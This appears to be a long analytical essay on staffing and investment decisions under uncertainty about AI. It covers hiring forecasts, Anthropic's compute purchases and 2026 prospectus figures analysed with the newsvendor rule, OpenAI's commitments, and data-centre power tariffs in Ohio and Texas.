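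Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a partial reversal. It stopped most hiring in 2023 and let its workforce shrink as people left. In early 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. By 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had conceded that the company had put cost ahead of quality, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. It kept the assistant and did not return to its old size. Klarna had overestimated how much of the work AI could do, although AI could do a lot of it.

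IBM, by contrast, said in early 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the US that year. It redesigned the jobs so that junior programmers would write less routine code and spend more time with customers. The increase is still only a plan, and chief executives have been optimistic about junior hiring before. In a poll reported by Market Realist's *New poll reveals CEOs are hopeful about AI's positive impact* (2025), two in three expected AI to increase it.

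### How executives' forecasts have turned out

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents whose organisations used AI expected it to reduce their total workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys.

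Even if every organisation that shrank had expected to, only 44% of the executives who forecast cuts would have been right. Executives have nevertheless become more confident, and 39% now expect AI to reduce staff in the coming year. If they overestimate by the same proportion as last year's group, about 17% will report a reduction.

Todd's scoring of AI predictions found that most people had underestimated how fast AI would improve, whereas executives overestimated its effect on jobs. Both can be true because a company has to reorganise its work before a better model can replace anyone. McKinsey's other figures are consistent with this. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% were using AI agents beyond the pilot stage in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Yet the share of all respondents who credited AI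 with any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, and only 6% reported both a profit effect of at least 5% and significant overall value from AI.

Nonetheless, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. They may be overestimating their gains, or spending the time they save on work that does not raise profits. In either case, a manager whose staff say they are a fifth faster should not assume that she can cut a fifth of them.

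### Young workers and the case for early movers

Payroll records give some support to companies that have hired fewer people because of AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, used data from the payroll company ADP to compare Americans in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found no sign of mass unemployment. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, while employment in the other three-fifths grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

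The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not dismissing them. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it more as an aid, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Young workers have lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice.

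Critics doubt that AI explains all of this. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, reports that other researchers have found a similar fall in hiring of young people in Britain and the US, but date it from 2022. ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of that year, so some of the decline may have another cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes these studies as comparing occupations' exposure to AI with employment trends, a method that can show a correlation but not its cause. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, has disputed how much AI will raise productivity, and his models give much lower estimates than Brynjolfsson's (Fortune (2026)).

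Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several weaknesses in their results. The gap shrinks when they control for education, part of it appeared before AI was in wide use, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. When they control for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results depend more on how they set up the calculation. But the gap remains when they exclude technology companies or control for remote work and interest rates, and it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

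The study also can't show whether employers are right. A company that has stopped hiring junior analysts because AI does their work well looks the same in the payroll data as one that has stopped because its managers expect AI to do so next year. Some of the 19% probably reflects forecasts rather than work AI has already taken over, since surveys have found employers making cuts in anticipation. But it is concentrated in jobs where people already delegate tasks to AI, which suggests that forecasts don't explain all of it.

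The experienced workers who are gaining started as juniors and learned on the job. Horses for Sources' *Don't hide behind AI to trim your belly fat* argues that entry-level posts partly served to train future managers and specialists. A firm that hires no graduates in 2026 will have nobody from that intake with five years' experience of its business to promote in 2031, which is the radiology problem on a smaller scale.

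### Advice to chief executives on AGI

The consultancy BCG advises chief executives to leave AGI out of their plans. It defines AGI as AI with expert skill across the full range of human abilities, and argues that no strategy could prepare a company for it because most office work would lose its economic value. It says leaders should instead prepare for "jagged" AI, which is excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and work out how it can help their existing staff. BCG supports this with a version of Pascal's wager, in which a person who cannot know the outcome chooses the option with the best possible result.

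The argument is the same as the one about *V* and *W* at the start, and it fails if some plans are worth more than others after AGI, for example because a company with savings could support its staff through the change. It also leaves out the case that matters most for staffing, in which AI falls well short of BCG's AGI but takes over one occupation almost completely. Mousa notes that machines already make 94% of content-moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram, so the head of a moderation department could reasonably worry about her team's jobs without believing in AGI.

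BCG's argument about access to models is more persuasive. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, although it later withdrew the order. A company outside the US that had dismissed its staff and relied on those models would have had neither staff nor models. Managers who replace people with AI should therefore ask both whether the model works and what they would do if they lost access to it.

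### Which staffing choices can be reversed

An employer can act on a forecast that comes true late, or ignore one that comes true early. The cost of each mistake depends mainly on how easily the employer can change course. In an invented example that leaves out the cost of running the AI, a junior employee costs £40,000 a year and does work worth £50,000. Dismissing and later replacing her would cost £30,000 in severance, recruitment and training.

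If AI can do an employee's job this year, dismissing her now saves the company £40,000. If it can't, the company loses £10,000 of profit on her work and spends £30,000 replacing her, a total of £40,000. Dismissal is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that AI can take over this year is above 50%. The executives in McKinsey's surveys were right at most 44% of the time. If she resigns, the company can leave the post empty for a year. It would have had to pay for recruitment anyway, so it risks only the £10,000, and waiting is worthwhile if the chance is above 20%.

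The times below are rough judgements, except for radiology.

| Choice | Cost if the forecast is wrong | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Leave posts empty when people resign | The remaining staff have too much to do. | Weeks or months for each post |
| Dismiss experienced staff | The company pays severance, then recruits strangers who don't know the business. | Months to recruit, and years to rebuild the knowledge |
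| Stop hiring graduates | The company has too few people to promote later. | Up to a year to restart, but the missing year groups stay missing |
| Close a specialist training programme | Patients or customers face a shortage. | Five or six years for radiologists |
| Keep everyone and wait | AI comes early, and the company pays people for work that AI could do. | One notice period |

Waiting to cut staff is generally the quickest decision to reverse, because an employer can usually dismiss people within months but cannot develop experienced staff that fast. Waiting is still risky for a company whose rivals cut first and charge less, since it may lose its customers before the notice period ends. That would happen only if the rivals' cuts worked, and the Gartner and McKinsey figures suggest that few have worked well so far.

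A company that is unsure can also hire fewer graduates instead of none. If it hires 50 a year instead of 100 for five years and AI proves slower than expected, it will have up to 250 people with some experience and can recruit the rest from competitors. That works only if competitors have kept hiring graduates. If most of them have stopped because of the same forecast, there will be too few experienced people to recruit.

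## How Anthropic decided how much computing power to buy

An employer that dismisses too many people can usually recruit again within a year or two, but a company that rents too many data centres may owe the rent for a decade. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects transformative AI within a few years. He must decide how much compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) to order before he knows whether customers will pay for it. He explained his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

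### Amodei's reasoning

Amodei was 90% sure that within ten years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners and can do any digital work a person can. He also had a hunch, at about 50/50, that it would take only one or two years, perhaps three.

He was less sure when the money would follow. He thought revenue might reach trillions of dollars one or two years after the geniuses arrived, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. An AI that invents a cure earns little until somebody tests the drug, wins approval for it and manufactures it. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reaches start-ups many months before large companies, whose lawyers and security staff have to approve it first.

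Data centres take a year or two to build and reserve, so at the start of 2026 Amodei was choosing Anthropic's compute for 2027. The company's run rate, its recent revenue multiplied up to a full year, had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years, to about $10 billion. If that growth continued, the run rate would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei could therefore have ordered $1 trillion of compute a year from late 2027, or $5 trillion over five years.

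He rejected that order because a small forecasting error would bankrupt Anthropic. He said no hedge could save the company if it bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to $800 billion. The same would happen if the growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold. So he bought enough to support revenue in the hundreds of billions. If tenfold growth continued, Anthropic would have to turn customers away, and if AI spread slowly, it could still lose money. He thought things would have to go "pretty badly" before the company was in financial trouble, because it sells mainly to businesses, whose spending he considers steadier than consumers', and because its profit margins are higher than its rivals'.

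### Patel's objection

Patel thought Amodei's cautious purchases made sense for someone who believed that trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. He argued that a person who really expected a country of geniuses within three years would want the biggest data centre he could get, because their work would be worth trillions. Even if banks and drug companies did not want the geniuses, they could start their own companies, or Anthropic could use them to improve its AI.

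Amodei answered that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027, and that if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead, a company that had bought for 2027 would already be bankrupt. He also doubted that $1 trillion of compute a year would bring substantially more than $300 billion would, because a model improves more slowly as its developer adds training compute. Patel replied that the difference would matter if a competitor bought the trillion. Amodei accepted that the competitor would gain something, but said it might go bankrupt first.

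In his last answer, Amodei estimated that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, AI companies together would spend trillions a year by 2028 or 2029, which is about what Patel thought a believer should expect. But Patel had asked about Anthropic, and Amodei would not give its figures, except to say that $100 billion a year by 2027 or 2028 was too low.

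### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers have a standard rule for buying before demand is known, named after a newspaper seller who must order the day's papers before her customers arrive. Suppose each paper costs her £1, sells for £3 and is worthless tomorrow. Ordering one too few means missing £2 of profit, and ordering one too many means losing £1. Another paper is worth ordering as long as £2 times the chance of selling it is more than £1 times the chance of not selling it. She should therefore keep adding papers until there is a two-in-three chance that she will have some left over.

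In general, the best order is the amount *Q* for which

P(demand falls short of *Q*) = *C*ᵤ / (*C*ᵤ + *C*ₒ)

where *C*ᵤ is the cost of buying one unit too few and *C*ₒ is the cost of buying one too many.

If each dollar of compute can support up to two dollars of revenue, buying a dollar too little costs Anthropic one dollar of profit, and buying a dollar too much wastes one dollar. Anthropic should therefore buy until the chance that demand will fall short of its compute reaches 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The two-dollar assumption is reasonable for a good quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, counting the compute it used for research as well as for customers. In a simplified model that Amodei gave Patel, $100 billion of compute supports only $150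 billion of revenue. Buying a dollar too little would then cost 50 cents of profit, and Anthropic should stop buying when the chance of a shortfall in demand reaches one in three.

The table applies the two-dollar assumption to a single year. The columns follow Amodei's cases, in which customers want $100 billion of Anthropic's services if tenfold growth comes a year late, $250 billion if growth is fivefold, and $1 trillion if tenfold growth continues on time. The last column is better than anything he projected. Each figure is the year's revenue minus the cost of compute, in billions of dollars, before staff and other costs.

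| Compute bought for the year | Customers want $100 billion | $250 billion | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| $300 billion | **−200** | −50 | +300 | +300 |
| $1 trillion | **−900** | **−750** | 0 | +1,000 |

Losses in bold are larger than Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, which totalled about $132 billion in mid-2026. The company had less when Amodei spoke, because it did not announce a $65 billion funding round until May.

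Suppose Amodei gave the four columns chances of 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. Under the newsvendor rule, he should buy $500 billion of compute, enough for $1 trillion of revenue. He would have a 60% chance of using all of it and a 20% chance of needing more. This purchase would earn $185 billion on average, more than any row in the table, but it would have a 40% chance of losing at least $250 billion, nearly twice the company's cash.

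The rule ignores that danger because a newspaper seller who orders too many copies today can order again tomorrow. Her good and bad days even out, but a bankrupt company cannot try again. To survive in all four cases, Anthropic could buy at most $232 billion, its cash plus the $100 billion it would earn in the worst case. That purchase earns $131 billion on average, so staying safe costs it $54 billion. The true limit is lower, because a contract lasts several years and Anthropic could suffer the same loss again in the second year.

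### Whether short timelines justify a bigger order

Patel is right that a more confident forecaster should buy more. The last $500 billion of a $1 trillion purchase pays off only if revenue exceeds $1 trillion, so buying it makes sense for somebody who thinks revenue that high is more likely than not. Amodei's stated beliefs do not go that far. If there is a 50% chance that the geniuses arrive by early 2028, and we suppose a 50% chance that trillions in revenue follow within a year, the chance of both is 25%. Anthropic would also have to share that revenue with its competitors. His caution is therefore consistent with a short timeline for the technology, because the purchase also depends on when the revenue arrives.

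His argument is weaker for later years. He told Patel it was hard to see how the industry's revenue could fail to reach trillions before 2030, which implies Anthropic should want far more compute by then. But data centres have to be reserved one or two years ahead, so he did not have to order compute for 2029 in 2026. He could wait to see how fast revenue grew, unless competitors bought the available chips first.

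Patel's point about geniuses who work on AI research also changes the calculation. If each dollar of unneeded compute produced research worth 30 cents, Anthropic would lose only 70 cents of it, and should buy until the chance of demand falling short of its compute reached 59% (1/1.7). But it could not pay for the compute with research, so the limit on its losses would stay the same.

### What happened in 2026

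Anthropic's run rate rose quickly after the interview. It was $14 billion in February and $30 billion by April (Willison, 2026), and Anthropic (2026) reported that it had passed $47 billion in May. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives more than $65 billion for July, but warns that a run rate projects current sales forward and that nobody outside Anthropic knows how the company calculates it. In a company growing this fast, the run rate can be far higher than annual revenue. Amodei put the run rate at $9–10 billion at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's revenue for that whole year was $4.6 billion.

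Anthropic published firmer figures in October, in the prospectus for its flotation, the sale of its shares to the public. It added third-quarter figures in an amendment on 2 November. The first-quarter figures below are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
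| January–March | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion | About $1.70 | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the nine months, but most of the loss involved no cash. Investors hold notes that they can exchange for Anthropic's shares, and accounting rules count the rising value of those notes as a loss. Mowshowitz calculates that the business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

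Anthropic had bought too little compute for 2026. It had ordered the capacity it used that spring 12 to 18 months earlier, around the end of 2024, when its annual revenue was $386 million. In its prospectus, it said it was consistently short of the compute it needed to meet demand. Amodei had told Patel that an AI company has to choose its compute before it knows how much of it customers will pay to use, so it makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it. The second quarter was consistent with this. Revenue more than doubled on capacity Anthropic had already bought, and the company made its first operating profit, although it had told investors to expect profits from 2028.

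The third quarter was different because Anthropic bought more compute. Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. Without another $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of $1.4 billion. Anthropic did not disclose how much more it paid for short-term compute, but if the premium were 50%, the extra cost would have been about $1.7 billion. That is small compared with the losses in the table, though it leaves out customers who went elsewhere and research that Anthropic postponed.

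A short-term market also changes the newsvendor calculation. If Anthropic can rent extra computing power at one and a half times the usual price, each dollar's worth it failed to buy in advance costs it only 50 cents extra. It should therefore again stop buying once there is a one-in-three chance that demand will fall short of what it has bought. But this works only while somebody has spare chips to rent, which is least likely when demand for AI is growing faster than everyone expected.

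Quarterly revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Growth of 47% a quarter for a year would multiply revenue by about 4.7, slightly less than the fivefold growth that Amodei had said would bankrupt a company that had bought enough computing power for tenfold growth. The third quarter's revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, barely above the July run rate, so sales may have been almost flat in August and September if Anthropic calculated the run rate in the same way.

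One quarter is weak evidence, since revenue was still twelve times that of a year earlier, and Anthropic released a stronger model in September. One commentator Mowshowitz quotes had bet that the run rate would not grow tenfold in 2026, and in October he gave himself only a 30% chance of winning. The technology seemed to be advancing on Amodei's schedule. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic wrote that AI might "imminently" bring about a dramatic acceleration in its own research. If both patterns continue, Amodei will have been right to fear a gap between capable AI and the revenue from it.

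### Nearly $900 billion of commitments

On 2 November Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. A later version of the prospectus gave $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Neither total includes the $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed sum, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

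These totals cover almost twenty years, so they can't be compared with one year's revenue. About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year, which is close to the smallest purchase in the table. The rest is due between 2031 and 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), and averages about $30 billion a year.

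If every dollar spent on compute supported two dollars of revenue, the compute for the years to 2030 would support about $200 billion of revenue a year. That is far less than a believer in Amodei's forecast would want in 2030, which supports Patel's reading of the purchases, but it is also what one would expect from a buyer who orders in stages. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Over the same period, leases it had signed but not begun rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion. Anthropic signed most of its contracts after seeing its revenue grow in 2026, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute.

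The purchase is risky, but less so than its total suggests. If revenue levelled off at $68 billion a year and compute cost $106 billion a year, Anthropic would lose $38 billion a year before paying its staff or the cloud companies that resell Claude. Its cash would last at most three and a half years. Payments also rise as suppliers deliver more capacity, so the last years of the decade will probably cost more than the average.

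### What Anthropic can cancel

Anthropic can leave some of its largest contracts more easily than others. The yearly figures below spread each contract's cost evenly over its term, except the figure for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is based on the full monthly rate.

| Supplier | Total | Period | Average per year | Early exit for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $37 billion | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
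| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | $32 billion | Only after a default |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $17 billion | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $7 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

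Together the five contracts average about $104 billion a year, close to an estimate by Tom's Hardware. Without SpaceXAI they average $67 billion, almost exactly four times third-quarter revenue. If demand stopped growing, Anthropic could cancel the SpaceXAI contract and pay for the other four from its existing sales, but it would have little left for anything else, including smaller contracts with the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre companies Nscale and Lambda.

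Anthropic's right to cancel its SpaceXAI contract is a hedge. Three months' notice would cost about $9 billion, at $3.1 billion a month, whereas Anthropic would owe Google or Amazon the unused part of its minimum for years. But SpaceXAI can also cancel on 90 days' notice, and it might do so when compute is scarce and Anthropic needs it most. Another hedge is software that moves work between chips from different makers, which lets Anthropic drop one supplier without rebuilding its systems.

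Anthropic is becoming less flexible in how it obtains compute. Through its Anthropic Direct programme, it leases chips and data-centre space itself and plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) puts lease payments under the programme at $125.2 billion over five years. The switch would have saved money in the third quarter of 2026, but it will lose money in any later quarter when demand falls.

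Its customers have made no similar promises. Most pay for what they use, and the five largest brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI developers who trained their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic would lose that revenue if it stopped them.

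### Who would bear the loss

Anthropic's shareholders would be the first to lose money. On 18 November the company sold shares at $83 each, with trading to begin the next day (Anthropic 2026). The company itself sold 956 million of the 980 million shares, raising about $79 billion before fees and bringing its cash to about $211 billion. The flotation is a hedge because Anthropic never has to repay shareholders. Its cash would now cover the $200 billion loss shown in the table for buying $300 billion of compute in a bad year, but not the losses from buying $1 trillion.

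Anthropic's suppliers would lose money next, and several are also investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion. Both also rent compute to Anthropic and sell Claude through their cloud services. Critics call such deals circular, because the same companies put cash into Anthropic and take it back as rent. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose its investment, its rent and its fees for reselling Claude at once.

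Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with chips that Google designed, has the most complicated position. In some deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, and Broadcom promises to cover the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The first such deal raised $35 billion, most of it backed by Broadcom, and Broadcom announced another of $63 billion in October. Utilities that build power lines for the data centres carry a separate risk.

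Anthropic also has a $15 billion credit line and may draw up to $77 billion in convertible notes from Broadcom, Google and Amazon. The notes raise the size of loss it could survive by less than $77 billion, because Google's share depends on performance targets and Amazon's on other conditions. Anthropic would probably fail to meet these if its revenue had just stalled. Lenders already see some danger in Anthropic's bonds, which Mowshowitz reports are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

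### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, committed itself earlier and on a larger scale. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected an annualised revenue run rate above $20 billion by the end of that year. He thought that having too little compute was both more likely and more harmful than having too much. Under the newsvendor rule, a buyer who believes this should order more than its median forecast of demand. Amodei objects to such a purchase because the rule doesn't account for bankruptcy. He told Patel that some competitors, whom he did not name, seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet".

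At the end of 2025 OpenAI had roughly twice Anthropic's revenue run rate and about thirteen times its total commitments, although Altman did not say how much of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion was binding. Spread evenly, that is $175 billion a year, so OpenAI's revenue would have to grow almost ninefold to cover the average bill. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by a little more than half from its level in the third quarter of 2026 to cover its average bill to 2030.

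The two companies' compute plans have since become closer in size. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and Anthropic's contracts for roughly the same period now total about $450 billion. Anthropic waited for its revenue before making commitments of this size. As a result, it had to buy short-term compute and left some customers unserved, but it would have been in much less danger if the revenue had not come.

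OpenAI also shares its costs differently. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to split the cost of Stargate, its $500 billion data centre project, with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. These partners would bear some of the loss if demand fell short. It is harder to judge how much OpenAI itself would owe, because the company has postponed its stock market listing until at least 2027 and has not published a prospectus.

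## Power companies and data centres that may not be built

Anthropic can cancel its SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice, but the power company that ran a line to the data centre cannot undo its investment. Power plants and transmission lines last about forty years, and a utility, the regulated company that supplies electricity or runs the wires, recovers their cost slowly through all its customers' bills. If a data centre closes early or never opens, households and other businesses usually have to pay for the equipment. Regulators call these stranded costs.

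Utilities also struggle to tell real projects from speculative ones. A developer can ask several utilities for power and build only where it gets the best offer, so one data centre may appear in several queues. Around Columbus, in central Ohio, customers used about 4,000 megawatts at peak in 2023. News From The States reports that AEP Ohio, the local utility, had already signed data-centre contracts that would double this by 2030, and that developers wanted another 30,000 megawatts. If the utility builds enough for every request, it risks being left with huge costs for equipment nobody uses, but if it waits to see which projects are serious, real customers may go without power for years.

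### Building half first

An invented example shows the value of waiting to build. A utility needs 500 megawatts of new plant for its ordinary customers, and a developer says its data centre will need another 500 in a few years. The utility can build a 1,000-megawatt plant now for $2 billion, or build half now for $1.2 billion and the other half for another $1.2 billion if the data centre opens. Building in two stages costs $2.4 million per megawatt instead of $2 million, because the builders have to set up twice.

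| Plan | Cost if the data centre opens | Cost if it doesn't | Average cost at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plant now | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Half now, the rest if needed | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |

If *p* is the chance that the data centre opens, building in stages costs an average of 1.2 + 1.2*p* billion dollars. This equals the $2 billion cost of building the full plant at once when *p* is two-thirds. The utility should start with half the plant if *p* is lower than that, and build the full plant if it is higher. At 50%, the option to expand later is worth $200 million. At 90%, building in stages would cost an average of $280 million more.

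If the data centre had to wait for the second half, and the utility lost $300 million of income in the meantime, the threshold would move to 53%. The option is also worthless unless the utility learns whether the data centre will be built before it has to order the second half. AEP Ohio made developers reveal this early by asking them for money.

### What AEP Ohio requires

AEP Ohio stopped taking new requests from data centres in central Ohio in March 2023, while it worked out how much its grid could carry. In May 2024, with more than 50 customers waiting, it asked the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), for a special tariff, a set of prices and conditions for one class of customer. Two groups proposed rival settlements that October. PUCO's final order, which Walmart (2025) attached to a filing in a Florida case, shows their terms side by side. PUCO adopted the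 settlement supported by AEP Ohio, PUCO's staff and consumer representatives, and rejected the one whose supporters included Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

| Term | Adopted tariff | Technology companies' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | New data centres above 25 megawatts | Any new customer above 50 megawatts, where AEP Ohio proves the grid is short of capacity |
| Minimum bill | Up to 85% of contracted capacity | Up to 75–85%, and lower for longer contracts |
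| Length of contract | A build-up of up to four years, then eight more | The same build-up, then eight, ten or twelve more |
| Leaving early | Five years after the build-up, for three years' minimum charges | After year five for one year's charges, or after year seven or nine for nothing on the longer contracts |
| Capacity it can pass to another customer | Up to 25% | Up to 50% |

A data centre that contracts for 200 megawatts and uses only 80 must therefore pay for 170. Under the old tariff, the minimum was 65%, or 130 megawatts, according to the law firm Vorys. A customer with a four-year build-up can leave after year nine if it pays an exit fee of three years' minimum charges. Its contract would otherwise have ended after year twelve, so it pays at least twelve years of minimum charges whether or not it leaves early.

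AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* also requires developers, before they receive power, to pay between $10,000 and $100,000 for an engineering study and show that they control the site. A developer that cancels, or delays by more than a year, must repay everything AEP Ohio spent on building for it. Most must also post collateral worth half the minimum charges for the whole contract. Only companies with both a strong credit rating and cash of more than ten times the collateral are exempt.

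### The argument over fairness

According to Area Development's *AEP Ohio Proposes Controversial Data Center Rate Hike Amid Power Demand Surge*, technology companies called the original plan "discriminatory" and "unreasonable", and a Google executive warned that it could make Ohio less attractive for future projects. Their objection had some merit, because a steelworks of the same size needs the same wires. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association made the same complaint in *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff* (2025) and added that the evidence for the tariff was too weak.

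The commission voted 5–0 for the tariff in July 2025. On discrimination, it said that data centres carry more risk than other customers and a different kind of risk. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, quotes the order's phrase "systematic, data center industry-wide risks". Factories tend to close at different times and for different reasons, so a utility with many of them rarely loses them all at once, but data centres built for AI could all lose their customers in the same year. AEP Ohio had also argued that some data centres lack permanent buildings and could move easily.

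Consumer advocates sided with the regulator. Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) claims that the technology companies' version would have moved more of the cost onto household bills. The Counsel signed the winning settlement, so it is hardly neutral, but the terms in the table support its claim. If a customer can leave sooner and pay less, other customers have to pay for more of the line.

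### How far the queue shrank

AEP Ohio's data centre queue shrank sharply after the utility lifted its moratorium. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* gives the figures from the utility's February 2026 letter to the regulator. Developers asked for studies covering 13,023 of the original 30,000 megawatts, at 36 sites, and then signed contracts for 5,642. About 57% of the remaining megawatts dropped out at each step.

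Zach Miller, who manages data-centre connections for AEP Ohio, told Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, that the rules were meant to separate real projects from "tire kickers". The first step is good evidence that they did, because a 100-megawatt data centre costs at least hundreds of millions of dollars and nobody abandons a serious one over a $100,000 fee. The second step is harder to interpret, because the contracts were demanding enough to put off some real customers, who may have gone to other states. Moving has since become less attractive, because regulators in Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia have approved similar tariffs for AEP's other utilities, according to Utility Dive.

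The shrinking queue also vindicated some of AEP Ohio's critics. Its parent company, AEP (2025), told the regional grid operator PJM that its forecast for Ohio would include every project that had paid for a study. PJM uses such forecasts to buy generating capacity for future years, so a forecast that is too high raises bills before anyone has built anything. Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast* reports the manufacturers' claim that the resulting forecast of 13 gigawatts was at least 3.3 gigawatts too high. Within days, AEP Ohio announced that developers had signed for 7.4 gigawatts less than the forecast.

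The tariff covers only part of AEP Ohio's risk. The utility had signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts of data centres, 68% of its contracted data-centre load, before the new rules began. Those customers keep their old terms for now.

Demand has also returned, mostly from one customer. Howland (2026) reports in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* that AEP's contracts with large customers across all its states rose 22% to 84 gigawatts by October 2026, mainly because of a 10.4-gigawatt data centre in Ohio. That data centre would use nearly twice the total power developers had signed for under the tariff by February. Its developer, SoftBank's SB Energy, plans gas plants of about the same capacity beside it.

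### Texas

Texas has a much longer queue. By late July 2026 developers had asked the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). Customers on that grid have never used more than 91 gigawatts at once. The chairman of the state's utility commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

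Texas had already passed a law in 2025, Senate Bill 6, that requires customers seeking to connect 75 megawatts or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, show that they control a site and put up money before ERCOT studies their project. ERCOT planned to study the first group of projects together in a round called Batch Zero. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) puts the price of entry at $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, or $10 million for a 200-megawatt data centre.

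On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue before the state connected any more, partly because some had ignored a survey of their water and power use. ERCOT halted Batch Zero the same day and stopped letting large data centres switch on. In September Abbott halted their environmental permits. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the state resumed permits in mid-November but, as of 28 November, had given no public sign of lifting the halt on connections.

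ERCOT sorted the requests in September while the halt continued. It conditionally put 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and 127.9 in a second, and excluded 302.2. The three figures add up to more than the August queue, so ERCOT must have counted differently. The two tiers it kept still total about twice the record peak, and their developers have made far smaller commitments than developers in Ohio.

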